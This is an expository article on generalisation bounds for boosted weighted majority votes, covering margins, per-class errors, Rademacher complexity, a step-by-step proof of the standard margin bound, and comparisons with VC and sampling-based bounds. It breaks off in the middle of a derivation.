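# Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Majority Votes and for the Error on Each Class

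## Weighted votes, margins and the error on each class

In machine learning, a majority vote is a classifier that combines the predictions of many simpler classifiers and outputs the label that gets the most votes. A weighted vote counts some classifiers more than others. The vote can be accurate even when each simple classifier is only a little better than a coin flip. It is hard to know how much worse the vote will do on new data than on its training data. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels, is a standard tool for bounding this gap. The usual bounds concern the error over all examples together. When one class is rare, that error can be low even if the classifier misses most of the rare class, so the error within each class needs its own bounds.

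### Training error and true error

An example is a pair (x, y), where x describes an object such as a scan or a bank transaction, and y is its label, +1 for positive or −1 for negative. A training sample is n such pairs. The theory assumes that they are independent draws from one fixed but unknown probability distribution, and that new examples come from the same distribution. Ten scans of one patient are not independent, for example, and if a clinic changes its scanner after training, the new scans come from a different distribution.

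The overall error L of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from the data distribution. We can't compute L because we don't know that distribution, but we can estimate L with the training error, the fraction of training examples that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the data, the training error equals L on average, and with 10,000 examples its standard deviation is at most half a percentage point.

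Training error tends to be lower than the error on new examples, because a learning algorithm picks a classifier that does well on the training data, and the best score among many is partly luck. If 1,000 classifiers all guess by coip flip on a sample of ten examples, any given one labels all ten correctly with probability 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of them does so is about 62%. That classifier would have a training error of zero and get half of all new examples wrong. The gap is smaller in real cases. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) combined decision trees on a benchmark called "letter", which has 26 classes. With five trees, the vote made no mistakes on the training data and had an error of 8.4% on the test data.

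The usual remedy is a uniform bound, which holds for every classifier in a class at once and so for whichever one training picks. Proving such a bound requires controlling the largest gap between true error and training error over the whole class. The more labellings the class can produce, the larger that gap can be. The lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* start with the problem of controlling this gap.

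### Votes and margins

A weak hypothesis, which many papers call a "base classifier", is one of the simple classifiers that go into a vote. It maps each x to a number between −1 and 1, often just −1 or +1. H denotes the set that the weak hypotheses are chosen from. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, compare them to a gambler's rules of thumb, such as betting on the horse that has recently won the most races. A common choice is the decision stump, a rule with a single test.

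A weighted vote takes weak hypotheses h₁, …, h_T and weights a₁, …, a_T that are non-negative and sum to 1, and forms the average

$$f(x) = a_1 h_1(x) + \dots + a_T h_T(x).$$

The predicted label is the sign of the weighted average f(x), and equal weights give a plain majority vote. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of H, written conv(H). Rigollet and Tong (2011) point out in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* that the signs of the functions in conv(H) are exactly the weighted majority votes.

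The margin of an example is y f(x). If the weak hypotheses output only −1 and +1, the margin equals the weight of the correct votes minus the weight of the wrong ones. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive exactly when the vote is right. A margin of zero is a tie, and the convention is to count it as a mistake. Here is a vote with three weak hypotheses, with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, on four training examples:

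| Label y | h₁ (0.4) | h₂ (0.4) | h₃ (0.2) | f(x) | Margin y f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The vote gets the third example wrong, so the training error is 1/4. The second example is right, but barely.

The margin loss at ρ is the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most ρ, so it counts a correct prediction with a small margin as an error. At ρ = 0.3 the second and third examples both count, and the margin loss is 1/2. Equal weights would give the same four predictions, because any two of the hypotheses outvote the third with either set of weights. But the margins would be 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 and 1, and the margin loss at 0.3 would fall to 1/4.

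Proofs also need a smoother version of the margin loss, called the ramp loss, because the margin loss jumps at ρ. Ngo (2011), in *AdaBoost*, defines both. The ramp loss of an example is 1 if its margin is zero or less, 0 if its margin exceeds ρ, and falls linearly with slope −1/ρ in between. In the weighted example, the second row has ramp loss 1 − 0.2/0.3 = 1/3, the third has 1, and the other two have 0, so the average is 1/3. This is between the training error of 1/4 and the margin loss of 1/2, as it always is, because each example's ramp loss is at least its zero-one error and at most its margin loss.

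The bounds hold however one chooses the weights of the vote. The best-known method for choosing them is AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995. It keeps a set of weights on the training examples, equal at the start. In each round a simple learning algorithm looks for a weak hypothesis with a small weighted error ε, the total weight of the examples it gets wrong. The edge, γ = 1/2 − ε, is the amount by which the hypothesis beats a coin flip. AdaBoost gives the hypothesis a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and that of each correct one by e^(−α), and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With ε = 0.3, the edge is 0.2, α is about 0.42, and the update raises the misclassified examples' share of the weight from 30% to 50%. Mohri notes in *Boosting* that this choice of α produces an even split for any ε. The next weak hypothesis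 therefore has to do better than chance under weights that leave the last one no better than chance. Dividing each α by the sum of the α's at the end gives the weights of the vote.

Freund and Schapire proved that the training error of the weighted vote is at most exp(−2 Σ γ_t²), where γ_t is the edge in round t. If every edge is at least 0.1, then 500 rounds bring this bound below 0.00005, which means no training mistakes on 10,000 examples. But the edges may not stay that large. Schapire and colleagues observe that in practice the weighted error increases from round to round, possibly up to one half, as the weight concentrates on the hard examples.

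### The error on each class

The class-conditional errors are the probabilities of a mistake given the true label:

$$L_+ = P\big(y f(x) \le 0 \mid y = +1\big), \qquad L_- = P\big(y f(x) \le 0 \mid y = -1\big).$$

In a medical test where "positive" means ill, L₊ is the share of ill patients that the test misses and L₋ is the share of healthy patients that it flags. The two mistakes seldom cost the same. Rigollet and Tong give the case of a malignant tumour, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If p is the probability of a positive label, the overall error is the average of the two, weighted by class size:

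$$L = p\,L_+ + (1-p)\,L_-.$$

When positives are rare, L₊ has little weight in this average. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are positive, and a classifier makes 500 mistakes, all on positives. Its overall error is 5%, but it misclassifies half of the positives and none of the negatives. Another classifier with the same overall error might make 50 mistakes on positives and 450 on negatives, which is an error of 5% on each class. Since p L₊ is at most L, the overall error does bound the error on positives, but only by L/p, which here is 0.05/0.1 = 50%. A classifier that labels everything negative misclassifies every positive, yet its overall error is only 10%. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, give this as a reason for controlling the two errors separately when the classes are imbalanced or one of them is scarce.

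L₊ is the error rate among positive examples, so it differs from the joint probability that an example is positive and the classifier gets it wrong, which is p L₊. For the classifier with 500 missed positives, the joint probability is 500/10,000, or 5%, while L₊ is 500/1,000, or 50%. The joint probabilities for the two classes add up to the overall error, but the conditional errors do not. A bound on the joint probability becomes looser when converted to a bound on L₊, because the gap between the true and training values is divided by p. If a theorem guarantees that the joint probability is at most 0.02 above its training value and p = 0.1, then L₊ is guaranteed to be at most 0.2 above its training value.

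The estimate of L₊ is the number of mistakes on positives divided by n₊, the number of positive examples in the sample, and not by n. L₋ is estimated the same way with n₋. Each estimate exists only if the sample contains that class. With p = 0.1 and 20 examples, there is about a 12% chance of drawing no positives.

### Rademacher complexity

Fix n points x₁, …, x_n and throw away their labels. Replace them with random signs σ₁, …, σ_n, each +1 or −1 with probability one half, independently. Then look for the member of H that agrees best with these signs, and average its score over all the ways the signs could fall. That average is the empirical Rademacher complexity of H on those points:

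$$\hat R_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \Big( \sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i) \Big).$$

Here "sup" is the largest value over H (strictly, the least upper bound), and the expectation is over the signs. The expected Rademacher complexity, R_n(H), is the average of this quantity over random draws of the n points. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* describes Rademacher complexity as a measure of how well the class correlates with random noise.

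With two points, we can compute it by hand. Suppose the first point lies to the left of the second, and h outputs −1 on the first and +1 on the second. There are four sign patterns, each with probability 1/4. The table gives the best score for four classes: h alone; h together with −h; threshold rules, which output −1 to the left of some cut-off and +1 to its right; and a class that can produce every labelling.

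| Random signs | h alone | h and −h | Threshold rules | Every labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (+1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, +1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0** | **1/2** | **3/4** | **1** |

A single hypothesis has complexity 0 on any number of points, because its agreements and disagreements with the random signs cancel on average. This matches the earlier remark that training error is an unbiased estimate for a classifier fixed in advance. With the pair, we can fit the signs a little better by choosing whichever of h and −h agrees with the majority of them. The threshold rules can match every pattern except +1 on the left and −1 on the right.

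On three points the complexities are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. For the pair, the complexity on a large sample is about 0.8/√n, or 0.008 with 10,000 points. A class that fits every labelling of the points is said to shatter them, and its complexity is 1 however many points there are. Zero training error is no evidence that such a class will predict well, because some function in it would also fit labels chosen by coin flips.

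When the hypotheses output only −1 and +1, a hypothesis that scores c on the random signs gets a fraction (1 − c)/2 of them wrong. So a complexity of 1/2 means that the best hypothesis in the class, chosen afresh for each draw of the signs, gets a quarter of them wrong on average.

The Rademacher complexity of conv(H) is the same as that of H, even though conv(H) contains infinitely many votes. The proof of the standard bound relies on this equality.

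Papers define Rademacher complexity differently, which changes the constants in the bounds. The definition here uses the factor 1/n and no absolute value. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use 2/n and take the absolute value of the sum before maximising. On the two points above, their definition gives 1 for h alone, where the table has 0, and 1 for the pair, where the table has 1/2. For classifiers with outputs −1 and +1, their bound on the overall error adds half of their complexity to the training error, while the bound in *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* adds all of the complexity as defined here. If H contains −h whenever it contains h, the absolute value makes no difference, so their complexity is twice the one here and the two bounds are identical.

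## Proof of the standard bound for weighted votes

Fix a margin ρ between 0 and 1 and a failure probability δ before looking at any data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, every weighted vote f in conv(H) satisfies

$$L(f) \le \hat L_\rho(f) + \frac{2}{\rho}\, R_n(H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where L̂_ρ(f) is the margin loss at ρ. Call the middle term the complexity term and the last one the confidence term. The right-hand side does not mention how many weak hypotheses the vote combines.

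Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002) proved a bound of this form in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, and Bartlett and Mendelson published a close variant the same year. The constants above are those in the textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning* (Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar, 2018), which follows Koltchinskii and Panchenko's approach to the proof.

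The proof has four steps. First, bounded differences show that the largest gap between true and training loss hardly varies from one sample to the next. Symmetrisation then bounds the average of that gap by how well the losses can fit random signs. The contraction lemma replaces the losses with the scores f(x), which introduces a factor of 1/ρ. Finally, the scores of all the votes fit random signs no better than the members of H do.

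### Step 1: the largest gap hardly varies

Let G be a set of loss functions g(x, y) with values between 0 and 1, one for each classifier under consideration. Write E[g] for the expected loss on a fresh example and Ê_S[g] for the average loss on the sample S. The largest gap over the whole set is

$$\Phi(S) = \sup_{g \in G}\big(\mathbb{E}[g] - \hat{\mathbb{E}}_S[g]\big).$$

Every g satisfies E[g] ≤ Ê_S[g] + Φ(S), so an upper bound on Φ(S) gives a bound on E[g] that holds for all g simultaneously.

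Replacing one example in S changes one of the n terms in each average Ê_S[g] by at most 1, so the average changes by at most 1/n. The gap for each g therefore also changes by at most 1/n, and so does the largest gap, Φ.

McDiarmid's inequality, from 1989, applies to any function with this kind of stability. Suppose F depends on n independent inputs, and changing input i alone changes F by at most c_i. Then

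$$P\big(F - \mathbb{E}F \ge t\big) \le \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\Big).$$

We reveal the inputs one at a time and track the expected value of F given the inputs revealed so far. Each new input changes that expectation by a random amount with mean zero and range at most c_i. By Hoeffding's lemma, each change contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²c_i²/8) to the mean of exp(λ(F − EF)). The result follows from Markov's inequality with the best choice of λ.

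Here every c_i is 1/n, so the squares add up to 1/n and the probability is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Phi(S) \le \mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the entire confidence term, and it does not depend on H or ρ. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.012 for δ = 0.05 and only 0.026 for δ = 10⁻⁶. The proof relies most heavily in this step on the independence of the examples.

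### Step 2: a second sample and random signs

It remains to bound the average of Φ(S), which still contains the unknown expectation E[g]. The trick is to draw, in imagination, a second sample S′ of n fresh examples. The average of Ê_S′[g] over such samples is exactly E[g]. Writing z_i for the examples in S and z′_i for those in S′,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S) = \mathbb{E}_S \sup_{g}\, \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big(\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{S'}[g] - \hat{\mathbb{E}}_S[g]\big) \le \mathbb{E}_{S,S'} \sup_{g} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(g(z'_i) - g(z_i)\big).$$

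The inequality holds because choosing the best g separately for each S′ can only do better than choosing one g for all of them.

The examples z_i and z′_i come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing on average. A swap flips the sign of the i-th term. So we can flip a fair coin σ_i for each pair, multiply the term by the result, and leave the expectation as it was:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S,S',\sigma} \sup_{g} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\big(g(z'_i) - g(z_i)\big) \le \mathbb{E}_{S',\sigma} \sup_{g} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(z'_i) + \mathbb{E}_{S,\sigma} \sup_{g} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (-\sigma_i)\, g(z_i).$$

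Since −σ_i is as much a fair coin as σ_i, each of the two terms on the right equals R_n(G). The unknown expectation has gone, and in its place stands the ability of the losses to line up with coin flips. Together with step 1 this gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every g in G,

$$\mathbb{E}[g] \le \hat{\mathbb{E}}_S[g] + 2R_n(G) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The factor 2 appears because g is chosen separately for each of the two samples. For a single classifier with outputs −1 and +1, the zero-one loss is (1 − y h(x))/2, and its factor of 1/2 cancels the 2, so the bound adds R_n(H) only once.

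### Step 3: from the loss to the score

One could now take G to be the zero-one losses of all the weighted votes. The result would be true but often empty, because the signs of votes can fit random labels perfectly even when H is very simple. The proof uses the ramp loss instead, which as a function of the margin u is

$$\varphi_\rho(u) = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, 1 - u/\rho)\big).$$

The slope of the ramp loss φ_ρ is at most 1/ρ in absolute value. Let G consist of the functions φ_ρ(y f(x)) for f in conv(H). The bound from step 2 implies that the expected ramp loss of every vote is at most the sum of its average ramp loss on the sample, 2R_n(G), and the confidence term. Because the ramp loss lies between the zero-one loss and the margin loss, its expected value is at least L(f) and its average on the sample is at most L̂_ρ(f).

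The contraction lemma, which goes back to Ledoux and Talagrand's 1991 book on probability in Banach spaces, now bounds the complexity of the ramp losses in terms of the complexity of the scores. Applying a function of slope at most 1/ρ to every value multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/ρ. The lemma's proof removes the ramp from one example at a time.

Fix the sample and write u_i = y_i f(x_i) for the margins of f and u′_i for those of another vote f′. Fix all the signs except the last, and let A(f) be the sum of σ_i φ_ρ(u_i) over the first n − 1 examples. Averaging the best total over the two values of σ_n gives

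$$\tfrac12 \sup_{f}\big[A(f) + \varphi_\rho(u_n)\big] + \tfrac12 \sup_{f'}\big[A(f') - \varphi_\rho(u'_n)\big] = \tfrac12 \sup_{f,f'}\big[A(f) + A(f') + \varphi_\rho(u_n) - \varphi_\rho(u'_n)\big].$$

The difference of the two ramp losses is at most |u_n − u′_n|/ρ, so the right-hand side is at most

$$\tfrac12 \sup_{f,f'}\big[A(f) + A(f') + |u_n - u'_n|/\rho\,\big].$$

Exchanging f and f′ leaves A(f) + A(f′) alone and reverses the sign of u_n − u′_n. The pair that attains the supremum can therefore always be listed in the order that makes this difference positive, and the absolute value is unnecessary. Without it, the expression splits again into a part with f and a part with f′:

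$$\tfrac12 \sup_{f}\big[A(f) + u_n/\rho\big] + \tfrac12 \sup_{f'}\big[A(f') - u'_n/\rho\big].$$

This is the average over σ_n of the best value of A(f) + σ_n u_n/ρ. The last example now contributes its margin divided by ρ instead of its ramp loss. Repeating this step for each of the other n − 1 examples proves the lemma.

We still need the complexity of the margins y_i f(x_i). Whatever the label y_i is, σ_i y_i has the same distribution as σ_i, so the margins have the same Rademacher complexity as the scores f(x_i). LORIA's *Error bounds for binary classification based on Rademacher averages* gives this calculation step by step for any class of score functions. Therefore, R_n(G) is at most R_n(conv(H))/ρ.

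The 2002 papers and the textbook differ mainly in the constant in this step. Koltchinskii and Panchenko, and Bartlett and Mendelson, define complexity with an absolute value around the sum, and the contraction lemma for that definition has an extra factor of 2. If H contains −h whenever it contains h, both of their theorems amount to 4/ρ where the bound above has 2/ρ. The sharper lemma was already known, and Koltchinskii and Panchenko quote it later in their paper to handle maxima of functions.

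### Step 4: from the votes back to the weak hypotheses

Take any vote f with weights a₁, …, a_T, and fix the signs. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i) = \sum_{t=1}^T a_t \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h_t(x_i)\Big) \le \max_{t}\, \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h_t(x_i).$$

A vote's score against the signs is the weighted average of its members' scores, so it cannot exceed the score of its best member. Each weak hypothesis is itself a vote with a single member, so the supremum over conv(H) is at least the supremum over H. The two suprema are therefore equal for every draw of the signs, and R_n(conv(H)) = R_n(H).

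This equality can fail if the weights are allowed to sum to less than 1, as in Mohri's definition, rather than exactly 1. For the single hypothesis h on two points in the earlier table, the scores were 0, −1, 1 and 0. Giving h a weight of zero raises the −1 to 0, so the average rises from 0 to 1/4. If H contains −h for every h in H, the best score is never negative, so both definitions give the same average.

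Putting the steps together,

$$L(f) \le \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi_\rho\big(y_i f(x_i)\big) + \frac{2}{\rho}R_n(H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and replacing the ramp loss by the larger margin loss gives the bound as stated. The version with the ramp loss is slightly better and costs nothing extra.

### Why the score works and the sign does not

A lecturer at Université Paris-Saclay presents the equality R_n(conv(H)) = R_n(H) and then asks how we can go from single classifiers to ensembles without increasing the complexity. The question is reasonable because weighted votes can classify points in ways that no single weak hypothesis can.

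Suppose H contains every decision stump on a line, in both directions, and the two constant rules. No stump can label three points in the pattern +, −, +. Treating that pattern as a draw of the random signs, the table shows the scores of three members of H and of their equal-weight vote.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Score against (+, −, +) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| h₂ | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1/3 |
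| h₃ | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1/3 |
| f, the average of the three | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The sign of f | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

The average scores 1/3, the same as each of its members, as step 4 requires. Taking the sign of the average raises the score to 1. Step 4 does not apply after that change, because it requires the score to be linear in the weights and the sign maps every positive value, however small, to 1.

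The same construction works for any number of points on the line. A labelling that changes k times from left to right needs k stumps, or k stumps and a constant, and the vote gets every point right with margin 1/k or 1/(k + 1). The signs of these votes can therefore fit any labelling, so their complexity is 1 at every sample size, while the complexity of the stumps themselves falls towards zero as the sample grows. On 10,000 points, coin-flip labels change about 5,000 times, so the vote that fits them has a margin of about 1/5,000. At that ρ the complexity term is 10,000 times R_n(H), which is far above 1, so the bound is vacuous.

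Step 4 also limits the margin that votes can reach on random labels. If a vote labels every point correctly with margin at least m, then its average score against those labels is at least m. The largest such margin, averaged over coin-flip labels, is therefore at most the empirical complexity of H. So a vote whose margin on the real labels is well above R_n(H) has a larger margin than votes can reach on average with random labels. This comparison enters the bound through the factor 1/ρ, which appears in place of any count of the voters.

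### Massart's lemma and the running example

To put numbers on the bound we need R_n(H). For a finite H whose members take values in [−1, 1], Massart's lemma gives

$$R_n(H) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln|H|}{n}}.$$

The proof, which the lecture notes from UMass also give, bounds the expected maximum of many random sums. Let Z_h be the sum of σ_i h(x_i) over the sample. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality moves the exponential inside the expectation, and a sum of positive numbers is at least their maximum:

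$$\exp\big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\max_h Z_h\big) \le \mathbb{E}\exp\big(\lambda \max_h Z_h\big) \le \sum_{h \in H} \mathbb{E}\exp(\lambda Z_h).$$

The signs are independent, so the expectation for one h is a product over the examples. Each factor is the average of exp(λh(x_i)) and exp(−λh(x_i)), and this is at most exp(λ²h(x_i)²/2), as a comparison of the two power series term by term shows. The values h(x_i)² add up to at most n, so the whole product is at most exp(λ²n/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ,

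$$\mathbb{E}\max_h Z_h \le \frac{\ln|H|}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda n}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln|H|/n), where it equals √(2n ln|H|). Dividing by n gives the lemma.

Now take 1,000 weak hypotheses and 10,000 examples, with δ = 0.05. The complexity R_n(H) is at most √(2 × 6.908/10,000) = 0.0372. At a margin of 0.3 the complexity term is 0.0372 × 2/0.3 = 0.248, the confidence term is 0.012, and the bound on the error is the margin loss plus 0.26. So if no training example had a margin of 0.3 or less, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most 26%. The guarantee depends strongly on the margin:

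| Margin ρ | Complexity term | Confidence term | Total above the margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.743 | 0.012 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.372 | 0.012 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.248 | 0.012 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.012 | 0.16 |

When ρ is below about 0.075, the total exceeds 1 for any data. A larger ρ always shrinks the complexity term but increases the margin loss, because more training examples have margins of at most ρ, so the best ρ balances the two terms.

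The bound depends only weakly on the number of hypotheses. Increasing that number to a million would raise the complexity term at a margin of 0.3 from 0.248 to 0.350. The number of examples matters more. With 40,000 examples, both terms halve and the total is 0.13.

Massart's lemma is fairly tight when the hypotheses are mostly unrelated. If 1,000 weak hypotheses behaved like independent coin flips, their best score would be close to the expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal variables, about 3.24, divided by √n. This gives a complexity of 0.032, compared with 0.037 from the lemma. Weak hypotheses that agree on most examples have a lower complexity, but the lemma gives the same bound for them because it depends only on how many there are.

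### The bound through the VC dimension

The older approach bounds the error of a vote by counting how many labellings the signs of votes can produce. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For a class with VC dimension D and a sample of n ≥ D examples, Mohri and colleagues derive the bound

$$L(f) \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(en/D)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

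For votes among T hypotheses from a class with VC dimension d, Mohri uses Freund and Schapire's bound D ≤ 2(d + 1)(T + 1) log₂((T + 1)e), which grows slightly faster than linearly in T.

In the running example, d is at most 9, because labelling ten points in every possible way takes 1,024 hypotheses and H has only 1,000. With T = 5, the formula gives a D of about 480, and the bound exceeds the training error by 0.62, not counting the confidence term. With T = 10, D is about 1,080 and the bound exceeds the training error by 0.83. With T = 100, D is more than 16,000, which exceeds the number of examples, so the formula no longer leads to any guarantee.

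If H is finite, the VC dimension of the votes is also limited regardless of the number of boosting rounds. For example, a vote among 1,000 hypotheses is a linear classifier applied to their 1,000 outputs, so its VC dimension is at most 1,001. The bound with D = 1,001 is still 0.81 above the training error, so it is of little use. If H is infinite, the VC dimension of the whole convex hull is typically infinite, as Koltchinskii, Panchenko and Lozano point out in *Bounding the generalization error of convex combinations of classifiers*. The stumps are an example.

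The VC bound adds its terms to the training error, and the margin bound adds its terms to the margin loss, which is at least as large. With 1,000 hypotheses and a margin of 0.3, the VC bound would be better only if the margin loss exceeded the training error by more than about 0.56, and then neither bound would be very informative. In 1998, Schapire and colleagues had already proved a margin bound that does not depend on T, with an additional logarithmic factor.

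The number of rounds still affects the margins. For AdaBoost, Mohri and colleagues show that if every weak hypothesis has an edge of at least γ, and ρ is at most 2γ, then after T rounds

$$\hat L_\rho(f) \le \Big[(1-2\gamma)^{1-\rho}(1+2\gamma)^{1+\rho}\Big]^{T/2}.$$

The bracket is below 1 whenever ρ is smaller than γ, and the margin loss then goes to zero exponentially fast. With an edge of 0.2 in every round, 200 rounds bring the margin loss at 0.15 below 1%. The complexity term at that margin is 0.496 in the running example, so the bound on the error is about 52%, which is worse than random guessing. Further rounds help only by allowing a larger ρ, and with this edge the bracket reaches 1 at a margin of about 0.21. For the formula to guarantee that the margin loss at 0.3 vanishes, the edge must be about 0.28 in every round, which means a weighted error of at most 22%. AdaBoost's weighted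 errors tend to drift up towards one half, so this condition is hard to meet.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko work out another choice of ρ for AdaBoost, the inverse of the total vote Σα_t before rescaling. The average ramp loss is then at most the product of 2√(ε_t(1 − ε_t)) over the rounds, where ε_t is the weighted error in round t. The complexity term is 2R_n(H) Σα_t, in the constants used here. The product falls with every round but the complexity term rises, so the bound again depends on the number of voters T. It is free of T only if ρ does not shrink as the vote grows. In the running example, with a constant edge of 0.2, the two terms reach their smallest total, about 0.73, after 12 rounds. Running 200 rounds at a fixed margin of 0.15 gives a smaller total.

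### Measuring the complexity on the sample

R_n(H) depends on the unknown distribution of the examples, but a second application of McDiarmid's inequality lets the empirical complexity R̂_n(H) take its place. Changing one example changes the empirical complexity of the ramp losses by at most 1/n, because they lie between 0 and 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the expected complexity of the ramp losses exceeds the empirical one by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Step 1, also run at δ/2, contributes another such term, and the factor 2 in front of the complexity doubles the new one. The result is

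$$L(f) \le \hat L_\rho(f) + \frac{2}{\rho}\hat R_n(H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Switching to the empirical complexity before contraction gives a smaller error term. The scores range from −1 to 1, so changing one example can change their empirical complexity by up to 2/n, and the error from switching after contraction would also be multiplied by 2/ρ.

In the running example, the confidence term in this version is 0.041, compared with 0.012 in the other version. Massart's lemma holds for each fixed sample, so it also bounds R̂_n(H), but using that bound gives a total of 0.29, which is worse than the other version's 0.26. The empirical version gives a smaller total when the measured complexity is below about 0.033. With 1,000 unrelated hypotheses, the measured complexity is 0.032 and the two totals are nearly equal. The gain is larger when many weak hypotheses make similar predictions,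 as stumps on the same feature with neighbouring cut-offs do.

Computing R̂_n(H) for 1,000 hypotheses takes 1,000 sums per draw of the random signs. For a large class it can be hard, because finding the best fit to random signs is the same problem as minimising the training error on random labels, as Mohri and colleagues observe. Bartlett and Mendelson show that even a single draw of the signs gives an estimate close to the expected complexity. But with 10,000 examples, their inequality only guarantees an accuracy of about 0.027 at the 95% level (in the convention used here), and the expected complexity is itself about 0.03, so it is better to average over many draws. Step 4 makes the computation practical for votes because the search runs over H instead of the infinitely many members of conv(H).

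### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

The theorem requires ρ to be fixed in advance, but in practice we would like to look at the training margins and pick the ρ that gives the smallest bound. Picking the best of many bounds requires the same kind of correction as picking the best of many classifiers.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko apply the theorem to the margins 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all at once. They give the k-th margin in the list a slightly larger confidence term, with √(ln k/n) added to a common amount t. The probability that the bound fails at the k-th margin is then at most exp(−2nt²)/k². The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, which is less than 2, so the probability of any failure is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Any ρ up to 1 lies between some margin on the list and twice that margin. Using the smaller value in place of ρ at most doubles 1/ρ, and it cannot increase the margin loss.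 With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, for every f in conv(H) and every ρ in (0, 1],

$$L(f) \le \hat L_\rho(f) + \frac{4}{\rho}R_n(H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\log_2(2/\rho)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Koltchinskii and Panchenko's version has 8/ρ because they use a larger constant in the contraction step. Mohri and colleagues give 4/ρ in their chapter on margins, but one formula in their boosting chapter has 2/ρ, which does not follow from the argument.

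The new logarithmic term adds only about 0.010 at a margin of 0.3, but doubling the complexity term brings the total in the running example to 0.52. A finer list of margins avoids most of this increase. If neighbouring margins differ by a factor c > 1 instead of 2, the complexity term is (2c/ρ)R_n(H) and the logarithm has base c instead of 2. With c = 1.01 the total at a margin of 0.3 is 0.29, so allowing ρ to be chosen afterwards adds about 0.03.

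Choosing a short list of margins before seeing the data adds even less to the bound. If we apply the original theorem to each of the ten margins 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 with a failure probability of 0.005, all ten bounds hold together with probability at least 0.95, and the confidence term rises only from 0.012 to 0.016. The analyst can then look at the data and use the smallest of the ten bounds.

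## Tighter bounds and the lower bounds that match them

In the running example the standard bound adds 0.26 to the margin loss, and part of that number comes from the method of proof. When all the training margins are large, other proofs give an excess that shrinks almost as fast as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Lower bounds show how far such improvements can go. For a finite H, most of these results depend on the size of H, the margin and the sample size through one quantity:

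$$q = \frac{\ln|H|}{\rho^2 n}.$$

With Massart's lemma, the complexity term of the standard bound is 2√2 · √q. In the running example q is 0.0077 and √q is 0.088, so a bound of order q could be much smaller than one of order √q.

### A random average in place of the vote

Schapire and colleagues proved their 1998 bound without Rademacher complexity, by replacing the vote with the average of a few weak hypotheses drawn at random. The vote f gives weight a_h to each weak hypothesis h. The weights sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities, draw N weak hypotheses independently, and let g be their unweighted average. For any fixed x, the expected value of g(x) is f(x). By Hoeffding's inequality, g(x) exceeds f(x) by more than ρ/2 with probability at most exp(−Nρ²/8), and the same bound holds for the probability that g(x) falls short of f(x) by more than ρ/2.

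If f is wrong on a fresh example x, then either g has a margin of at most ρ/2 on x or g(x) differs from f(x) by more than ρ/2. The second event has probability at most exp(−Nρ²/8), so L(f) is at most the probability that g has a margin of at most ρ/2, plus exp(−Nρ²/8). By a similar argument, the fraction of training examples on which g has such a margin is at most L̂_ρ(f) + exp(−Nρ²/8), on average over the draw of g.

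It remains to compare g on fresh data with g on the sample, and there are at most |H|^N possible averages g. For one fixed average, the gap exceeds t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). The probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most |H|^N times as large, a step known as the union bound. Solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

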